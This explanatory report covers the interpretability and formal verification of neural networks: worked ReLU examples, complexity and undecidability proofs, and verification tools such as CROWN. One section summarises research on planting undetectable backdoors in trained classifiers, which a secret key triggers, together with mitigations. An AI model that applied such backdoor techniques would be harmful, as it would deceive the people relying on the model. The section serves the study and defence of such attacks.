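# Deep neural networks as black boxes: why they are hard to interpret and to check against desired properties

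## What deep networks, policies and properties are

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. Engineers use such networks to recognise images and speech, forecast the weather, steer vehicles and generate text. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples, so nobody writes down the rules the network uses. Anyone who has the trained network's file can print every weight and repeat the calculation exactly. But a reader cannot tell from the printed weights what the network will do with a new input, or whether it always meets a requirement. People call such a system a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings.

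### A network small enough to read

A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it by a table of weights A, a list of constants b (the biases) and an activation function f. The layer computes f(Ax + b) from an input x. Each unit in the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and its own bias, and applies f to the sum. A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero for anything else. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

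Here is a complete network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The weights are 1 and −1 for h1, −1 and 1 for h2, and 1 and 1 for the final sum; the biases are zero. For the inputs 5 and 2, h1 = ReLU(3) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(−3) = 0, so y = 3. For the inputs 1 and 5, h1 = 0 and h2 = 4, so y = 4. Whichever input is larger, one unit outputs the difference and the other outputs zero, so y = |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two numbers. Without ReLU, the two units would cancel and y would be zero for every input.

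Training finds weights without anybody reasoning about distances. Suppose the final sum gave h1 a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and the training data contained the example "inputs 5 and 2, correct answer 3". For these inputs h1 is 3, so the network returns 1.5, a squared error of (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the training program raises the weight by 0.45 to 0.95, and the network then returns 2.85. A real run adjusts all the weights together, over many examples. Training uses only the error to adjust the weights, so nothing pushes them towards a form that a person can read.

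Bollig uses two networks of identical shape to show that even a small network can be hard to interpret. Each has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and its outputs are close to the first network's for some inputs but not for others. It returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79 for the input pairs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), but 96.55 for (93, 4) and 0.07 for (−5, −3).

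*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every weight in a hand-built network has a known role. Training may produce a network that computes the same overall function but with its units reordered, rescaled and entangled. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but reordering alone should not make a network much harder to interpret, since swapping h1 and h2 above changes nothing of interest. Entangled units are the more serious obstacle because they have no single role.

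### Three senses of "black box"

Sometimes "black box" means only that a model's weights are secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates proprietary models from models that are too complicated for any human to understand. Its main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses this distinction alongside an older list by Burrell (2016), which attributes opacity to secrecy, to scale and complexity, and to the audience's technical illiteracy. Publishing a model removes the secrecy, and the audience may be able to overcome its illiteracy with a good course.

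In a second sense, a network is a black box when its weights are open but nobody understands them. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a network's parameters may interact in such complex ways that, even when all their values are known, it is "almost impossible to understand, predict, or systematically intervene on" what happens to an input. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends this point to training, where designers may not understand how the network learned despite having full access to the process.

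Recent language models have begun to interpret small networks from their weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a game-playing network, with no tools, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout. The prompt did label what each input channel represented. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 without such labels on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model did local arithmetic well, but relied on familiar public datasets to explain what the outputs meant. When Ahmed renumbered one classifier's outputs, the model still found which outputs belonged together, but misnamed every pair of classes that it interpreted.

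In the third sense, a black box is a system whose behaviour people cannot predict. Mathematics and code specify a network completely, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes, but existing theory is often not enough to determine in advance the conditions under which the network will remain reliable. Researchers can still predict some things. For example, they can use smaller networks to forecast the final training error of a very large one before training it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore defines predictability in terms of "validity indicators" such as performance or safety, which people may be able to predict without predicting each output.

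Understanding a network's weights is not always enough to predict its behaviour. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, November 2026) reports a benchmark of 1,461 problems about deliberately small networks, in which GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights. It passed all 448 problems that could be answered from the weights alone, but only 514 of 742 (69%) where the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that GPT-6 Astra had not received. What a network will do depends partly on its inputs, which the weights don't reveal. A network can be hard to understand and hard to predict even when all its weights are available, and most research on checking networks is about these two problems.

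### Policies and properties

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The rule may be a network, a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or an ordinary program. A property is a requirement on behaviour, and a specification is a property written in a formal language so that a tool can check it. The following examples are simplified and treat the label an image classifier returns as its action.

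| Setting | Policy | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | From the distance, bearing and speed of a nearby aircraft to a steering instruction | Whenever another aircraft is dead ahead, near and approaching, the instruction is never "hold course" |
| Image recognition | From the pixels of a photograph to a label | For this photograph of a stop sign, no change of under 1% in any pixel's brightness alters the label |
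| Language-model agent | From the conversation and the results of earlier actions to a message or a command | The agent never deletes a file without the user's approval |

The stop-sign requirement is a local property because it concerns inputs close to one given input. Bollig defines this kind of robustness at an input x as the network assigning the same class to x and to every input x′ within a small distance ε of it. A global property, such as the aircraft or file-deletion requirement, covers all inputs or a whole region of them. Fairness in lending is also global, since it requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

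The small distance network has both local and global properties. Locally, if x1 stays within 0.5 of 5 and x2 within 0.5 of 2, then y stays between 2 and 4. Globally, y is never negative, because ReLU never returns a negative number. The difference matters a lot in practice, because a team that proves robustness around each of a thousand photographs still has no guarantee for a new one.

A controller acts repeatedly, and its surroundings change after each action, so its properties can describe behavior over time. Bollig's example is that whenever some variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below that threshold. Checking such a property requires a description of how the surroundings respond, in addition to the network's weights.

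### Testing, verification and interpretation

Testing checks whether a network behaves properly on the inputs someone tried, while verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a given set. For example, Bollig's second network satisfies the property "the output lies within 0.25 of the larger input" on all three published input pairs. But for the pair (93, 4), the output is off by more than 3.5. This pair is a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, and it disproves the property regardless of how many tests the network passed before.

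Anyone can confirm a counterexample to a property by running the network once, but proving that the property holds requires an argument that covers infinitely many inputs. The verification tasks that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani devised reflect this difference. A solver can show that two networks disagree somewhere in a range by submitting a single point of disagreement. To show that they agree throughout the range, it must submit a certificate that the grader can check, such as an upper bound on the difference between the networks' outputs.

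A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either that the property holds or that it does not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. They compute rough bounds that are certain to contain the network's true outputs. If everything within those bounds satisfies the property, they report a proof. Otherwise, they return "unknown".

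Interpreting a network means explaining how it arrives at its outputs, and its behaviour can be entirely uninformative about that. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks of noisy units, one with feedback between its units and one a plain chain, whose outputs had identical probabilities after a set delay. They proved that no number of trials could tell the two apart if each trial only set the input and read the output at that delay. Recording one interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 within about 17 trials. The team also trained thirty networks on one task, without designing them to match, and all reached 100% accuracy but differed in how many internal units carried the answer.

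If two networks agree on every input, they satisfy the same requirements on outputs, so someone who only wants to verify those requirements doesn't need to know which mechanism a network uses. The mechanism matters to someone who must predict behaviour on unchecked inputs, or who suspects that good behaviour in tests conceals something. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a network's computation from its weights and internal activity, also hope to use it for verification. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discussed using this understanding to prove properties of large, general AI systems, but judged that this was well beyond the field's capabilities at the time.

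### Why a hand-written program is easier to check

A programmer computing the distance between two numbers would write a function something like "if a is at least b, return a − b; otherwise return b − a", and would name it "distance" to show its purpose. The function's two inputs and single result form its interface, the boundary through which the rest of the program uses it.

A larger program, such as one for collision avoidance, might contain a part named "time to impact", with a note stating that it returns a number of seconds that is never negative. A checker can prove this once and rely on it when checking everything that uses the part. Engineers have proved that the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 meet their formal specifications. One standard method of proving programs correct depends on a person who understands why the program works and tells the proof tool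 what each part assumes and guarantees.

A trained network has units and layers, but nobody assigned functions to the individual units, so nobody can state what a given unit's output guarantees for the others. The purpose of the whole network is often hard to state too. Bollig remarks that it would be extraordinarily hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that if people could do it, they would probably not need the network.

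The contrast has limits. Even the people who maintain old code may be unable to understand it if its names are misleading. A network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions, so Bollig considers it open to formal verification in principle. However, a network has no places where the proof could be divided into smaller parts.

### Explaining one decision and understanding a policy

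For the inputs x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, a correct explanation of the distance network's output would be that y rises as x1 rises and falls as x2 rises. For the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 5, the reverse is true, so a person who has seen only the first explanation understands just that decision and those for similar inputs. The formula |x1 − x2| covers all inputs, and a person who knows it understands the policy.

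For large networks, the explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and that one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also distinguishes agreement from faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data she has used, so an imitation could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even if the model never uses race.

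Explanations of single images can also fail by looking the same for different labels. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a label. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She grants that such maps help show which part of an image a classifier does not use, so an engineer looking for a particular fault may still want one, but they give no grounds for trusting the classifier on the next image.

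### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how hard networks are to understand and check differs greatly in how broadly it applies. A mathematical proof holds for every network in the class it describes, but proofs of hardness usually concern the worst case, which may not arise in practice. Competitions between verification tools measure how well current programs can solve a chosen set of problems within a time limit. A case study shows what one team had to do to write a requirement down. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but mostly in networks much smaller than commercial ones. Surveys record what researchers believe and prefer. Records of deployed systems show what engineers built and regulators accepted, but seldom how an alternative design would have performed.

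## Mathematical results on how hard networks are to check and explain

Verifying a ReLU network means determining whether any input in an allowed set leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that this problem is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Later theorems extend the result to very small networks, explanations and deliberately hidden behaviour.

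### What NP-complete means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this property have a counterexample?" is such a question, because the counterexample is the proof.

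A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Many problems in scheduling, routing and logic are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would solve them all. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

The reverse question, "Does the property hold for every allowed input?", is complete for the class coNP, which means that "no" answers have short proofs but "yes" answers may not. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, some networks have properties that are true but have no short proof.

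### Translating a logic puzzle into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turned any such formula into a ReLU network and a property whose counterexamples are solutions to the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

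Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with literals l1, l2 and l3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (l1 + l2 + l3))

If all three literals are 0, this equals 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the result is 1.

An example from Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, has four variables and three clauses:

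(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

The corresponding network computes

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))
y2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − a) + b + (1 − c)))
y3 = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − b) + c + d))
total = y1 + y2 + y3

| a, b, c, d | y1 | y2 | y3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The values in the first row satisfy the formula, and those in the second row fail the middle clause. The last row is a problem. With every input at 0.5, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so the total is 3, and it would be equally perfect for a formula that has no solution. The network therefore needs a test that each input is really 0 or 1:

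x − ReLU(2x − 1)

For x between 0 and 0.5, the ReLU returns zero and the result is x. For x between 0.5 and 1, the result is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The test therefore gives zero only when x is 0 or 1. The full network outputs the total and four test results. The property to check is that no inputs between 0 and 1 make the total 3 and all four test results zero. This property is false for this formula, because a = 1, b = c = d = 0 is a counterexample, but it would be true for a formula without a solution.

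The construction uses one ReLU per variable and one per clause, not counting units that only pass a number along. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses becomes a network with about 1,300 ReLUs. That is small by current standards, but the variables can take about 2 × 10^90 different combinations of values.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed. The proof tried to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and a small number ε. But every input between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, including 0.5, which gives zero. Membership in NP also requires that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too, and Katz and colleagues did not show this. Sälzer and Lange supplied the missing argument. Once each ReLU is fixed as on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the network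 is linear. Finding a counterexample is then a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has one made of short numbers.

The difficulty comes from the number of patterns of on and off ReLUs. Checking one pattern means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time, but n ReLUs have 2^n patterns. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

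### Simple, narrow and noisy networks

Sälzer and Lange proved that verification stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They proved that it also stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive), and when each unit has at most two incoming connections.

Having few inputs helps more. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. With one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, there are at most roughly n^d regions, so a tool can check them one by one. For 100 units, that is about 10,000 regions with two inputs and 10^20 with ten. Even a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this brute-force method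 is essentially the best possible if 3-SAT requires exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), because the exponent in any algorithm's running time must then grow in proportion to d. Each extra hidden layer adds d to the brute-force method's exponent.

Verifying narrow networks is also hard if they are deep enough. The 3-SAT network above has one input per variable, so it gets wider as the formula grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that verification is NP-complete with only four units in each layer. They encode all the variables in a single input between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Successive layers then extract the digits one at a time.

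The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the two kinds of code, where the output can change gradually. Binary digits leave no such gap, because reading the first one means jumping from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so the construction also needs a small subnetwork that, when applied repeatedly, outputs zero only very close to a valid code. The output of a network with just one unit per layer can only rise or only fall as its input grows, and a computer can verify such a network in polynomial time. The question is still open for widths 2 and 3 when the input may be any number between 0 and 1.

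In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studied networks for which an adversary chooses weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight and bias. Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The noise matters because hard networks may depend on exact coincidences among their weights, as the 3-SAT network does when it needs a total of exactly 3. Trained weights are messier, and a little random noise might destroy such coincidences.

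The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or fail at least a tenth of their clauses under every choice of values. Even telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. For a formula with 600 clauses, the network's greatest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so a verifier that checks whether the output can exceed 190 can tell them apart. Noise would have to shift the output by 10 to change the answer. The chance of that is at most e^(−75), because the total of the many small errors usually stays close to its average, which is too small to change the answer.

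### Networks that run without a limit

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Checking a single pass through a ReLU network is always decidable, because a tool could try every combination of units being on or off and would eventually finish. A controller, however, may run repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input.

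In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that a network of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, when each output is fed back in as the next input. The network stores the machine's entire memory in the digits of its numbers. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such network, whether it ever reaches a given region, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem.

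State space models, an alternative to the transformers usually used as language models, process a sequence one symbol at a time by updating a running state. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, proved that it is undecidable whether any input sequence makes such a model give an accepting output. In their proof, the model simulates a machine with two counters, which it stores as running sums. They note that Sälzer and colleagues had obtained similar results for transformer encoders, and Bollig covers an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which also carry a state from step to step.

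These proofs rely on idealised assumptions, and the difficulty drops as limits replace them:

| Model | Limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ReLU network of width 4 | None | Undecidable |
| Repeated ReLU network of width 4 | Number of repetitions, given as an ordinary number | NEXP-complete |
| Repeated ReLU network of width 4 | Number of repetitions, given as tally marks | NP-complete |
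| State space model | None, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Undecidable |
| State space model (diagonal type) | A constant number of bits per number | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model | Input length, given as tally marks | NP-complete |

How the limit is written matters because seven digits can specify a million repetitions, so a short question can describe a very long run. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and it includes all of NP. In a diagonal state space model, each component of the state updates separately.

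With finite precision, a number can no longer hold unlimited information. Four 32-bit numbers have only 2^128 possible combinations, so a network that repeatedly updates them must either reach the forbidden region or return to an earlier state, and a search will eventually end. This holds only if the precision is fixed. Precision that grows very slowly with the input is still enough for undecidability, because each extra bit doubles the range, and counting to a million takes only 20 bits. Deployed models use a fixed number of bits and usually have a maximum input length, so undecidability does not apply to them directly.

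Verification remains NP-hard under these limits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that, for networks of width 6, the problem is NP-complete even when some error is allowed. The verifier need only distinguish networks that can come within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks that always stay more than 2δ away. The result holds for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

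### The difficulty of answering questions about decisions

Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans from a list of yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A rejected applicant might ask for the fewest facts that would have to change for approval. The bank might ask whether two of the facts guarantee rejection, whatever the others are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard such questions are for free binary decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin), linear classifiers (which compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and ReLU networks.

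| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts change the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these facts alone guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer facts guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many applicants would the model approve? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

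Σ₂ᵖ is above NP because a solver must find a set of facts and also establish that it works for every possible value of the others. #P is the counting counterpart of NP and consists of problems about how many solutions exist. Every polynomial result for decision diagrams also holds for decision trees.

Networks are never easier than the other two models on these questions, and under standard assumptions they are strictly harder than decision diagrams on all four. This supports the common belief that trees are easier to interpret. But the table also shows that some questions are hard even for readable models. Finding a small set of decisive facts is hard for decision diagrams, and counting approvals is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network.

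The comparison measures difficulty relative to a model's size, which favours trees. Suppose a rule approves an applicant when an odd number of 30 facts are true. A decision tree must check all 30 facts on every path and needs 2^30 leaves, or about a billion, while a ReLU network needs about 30 hidden units. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the tree's size is little help to the bank when the tree is this large. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions concern what people can understand. But it limits the tools that people use, because a program cannot quickly give exact answers to questions that are hard in this sense.

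Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considered the similar problem of when an input, such as a sensor or a form field, can be removed without ever changing a system's decisions. If a compact logic circuit computes the decisions, checking whether a given input can be removed is coNP-complete, even with only two possible actions. The clause and negation formulas above can turn such a circuit into a ReLU network of similar size, so the result also applies to networks with yes-or-no inputs.

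Simas also examined a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce the tree's decisions on 510 held-out inputs, but reproducing them on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs required fifteen. Comparing pairs of leaves established this without testing every input, because each leaf covers a box of inputs that all get the same prediction.

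In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of units and connections inside a network that reproduces some behaviour without the rest of the network. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) studied the complexity of finding such circuits. The 3-SAT example shows one reason the search can be hard. Suppose an engineer adds a unit that computes ReLU(total − 2) to a network's output. With inputs of 0 or 1, this unit is active only if the total is 3, so deleting it changes some output exactly when the formula has a solution. Proving that a circuit can safely leave out the unit is therefore as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Checking that a circuit reproduces the network's outputs on a sample of inputs is easier, but the unit might be active only on inputs outside the sample.

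### Behaviour that nobody can find efficiently

A dishonest trainer may hide behaviour in a network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor. The firm can then use a secret key to alter any application very slightly and obtain the decision it wants. They proved that, for certain models, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even if the bank has every weight and all the training data.

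This theorem covers models trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that chooses the first layer at random and learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. It assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which is based on the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar result covers random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a planted pattern in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem). For classifiers of any kind, Goldwasser and colleagues proved only a weaker result, which assumes that the bank can query the classifier but cannot read its weights.

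Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. In the classifier with the backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that receives a different label, so a sound verifier must refuse to certify that classifier as robust. A sound verifier that runs in polynomial time must almost always refuse the robust classifier too, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor.

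The theorem does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm exists for the underlying problem. It also concerns only detection, and a customer may be able to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers supply the random numbers for training and check that the trainer used them, but this works only if the training procedure is standard. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the trainer's alterations are.

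### From the worst case to actual networks

The proofs use networks constructed to encode logic problems, not trained networks. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness implies only that every correct algorithm is slow on some networks, not that such networks are common or that training ever produces them. Katz and colleagues expected their method to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably in practice. They tested it on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The general bound allows such a network about 10^51 linear regions, yet the method proved several properties, partly because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Competitions between verification tools are much better evidence of what is feasible in practice.

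Soltanalian's theorem narrows this objection slightly by showing that imprecise weights are not enough to make every network easy. But the theorem still starts from a network that an adversary designed, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

The theorems also probably don't distinguish networks from ordinary software. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Even a short program without loops can evaluate a 3-SAT formula, and checking that such a program never returns "true" is coNP-complete. Bournez and colleagues describe a narrow network as a program, with the network's width corresponding to the number of values the program keeps in memory, and conclude that such networks "capture the full hardness of program-like verification". Engineers have nevertheless verified the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel, where people could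 state what each part guarantees.

In practice, therefore, programs and networks seem to differ in whether a checker is given such structure. Simas makes this point precisely for the removal of inputs. An audit can run in polynomial time if it is given a suitable decomposition of the system or a proof that the system is symmetric, but finding and validating that structure is additional work. Training doesn't do this work, so whoever wants to check the network has to do it.

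A designer can also choose a network that is easy to check. Limiting the number of ReLUs or inputs can help, but restricting the width will not help much, as the results at width 4 show. Another option is an input-convex network, whose weights are restricted to make its output a bowl-shaped function of its inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that a computer can find one measure of such a network's sensitivity, the greatest ratio of output change to total input change, in polynomial time. Finding this measure is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

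Even then, the choice depends on the property. The distance network from the start of the report, which computes |x1 − x2|, is input-convex. Soltanalian points out that maximizing a sum of copies of it can amount to the maximum cut problem. Suppose some pairs of people in a group dislike each other. If each person is assigned a number between 0 and 1, the network can add up the distances between the numbers for all the hostile pairs. The greatest possible sum is the largest number of hostile pairs that can be separated by dividing the group between two rooms. For three people who all dislike each other, it is 2. Finding this maximum is NP-hard, so for large groups it is hard to verify that the combined network's output never exceeds a given limit.

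It is easy to verify that the output of an input-convex network never falls below a limit, because a search for the lowest output cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the global one. Other properties may be harder to check, so a designer needs to know which properties matter before choosing such a network. The designer must also accept that input-convex networks cannot compute some functions, such as the smaller of two numbers.

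## Competitions between verification tools

Since 2020, researchers have used an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), to measure how often verifiers succeed on networks trained for a purpose, which can't be learned from worst-case proofs. Every tool receives the same networks and properties, and must prove each property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The leading tools calculate bounds on a network's outputs and, when the bounds are too loose, divide the problem into cases.

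### Bounds and cases on the distance network

The distance network from the start of the report adds h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) to give y = |x1 − x2|. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks lower and upper bounds on each quantity. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The range of h2 is the same, so y lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The units h1 and h2 cannot both be 1, but the intervals do not record that they depend on the same inputs.

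Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Otherwise h1 is zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative within the allowed set. Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so n of them can produce up to 2^n cases, or about a million for 20 units. Often far fewer cases matter. In the distance network, settling one of the two undecided units also settles the other. A smaller input set can leave no units undecided. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5, then x1 − x2 is at least 0.1, so both units are decided.

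### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A better method than intervals is to enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formula that the CROWN algorithm uses. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

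λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. For both units of the distance network, l = −1 and u = 1, so

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

Adding these two lines gives y ≤ 1, because x1 and x2 cancel. CROWN therefore proves the property without splitting into cases. It succeeds where intervals fail because it expresses every bound in terms of the original inputs.

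The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. With slopes λ1 and λ2, the lower lines add up to y ≥ (λ1 − λ2)(x1 − x2). Choosing 1 and 0 gives only y ≥ −1, while any two equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. An extension called α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

Some true properties, such as y ≤ x1 + x2, still have to be proved by splitting into cases. The relaxation gives y ≤ 1, which does not prove this property when both inputs are near zero. When x1 ≥ x2, y − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2, which is never positive, and the other case works the same way.

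Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they are inconclusive, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one subproblem with the unit on and one with it off, and calculates new bounds for each. It discards a subproblem as soon as the bounds prove the property there. Splitting on 30 ReLUs in turn produces only 31 final subproblems if the verifier can discard one of the two at every split, but about a billion if it can discard none until it has split on all 30.

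Each subproblem adds a constraint, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and β-CROWN builds these constraints into the bounds. In this subproblem y = x1 − x2. The lowest value of x1 − x2 over the whole square is −1, at a point that violates the constraint. Where the constraint holds, subtracting β(x1 − x2) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so (1 − β)(x1 − x2) is still a valid lower bound on y. Setting β to 1 gives y ≥ 0. The full tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the α and β values together and uses a graphics processor (GPU) to bound thousands of subproblems at once.

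Verifiers can also reuse combinations of cases they have already ruled out. In the distance network, the inputs of the two ReLUs cannot both be negative, and this remains true if an engineer narrows the allowed inputs. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, recorded such conflicts and reused them in later checks of the same network. This made a series of related checks up to 1.9 times faster, a speedup that is useful but small compared with the exponential growth in the number of cases.

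### Rules and results of the 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The competition had 3,618 instances covering 553 networks. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with settings its developers had chosen.

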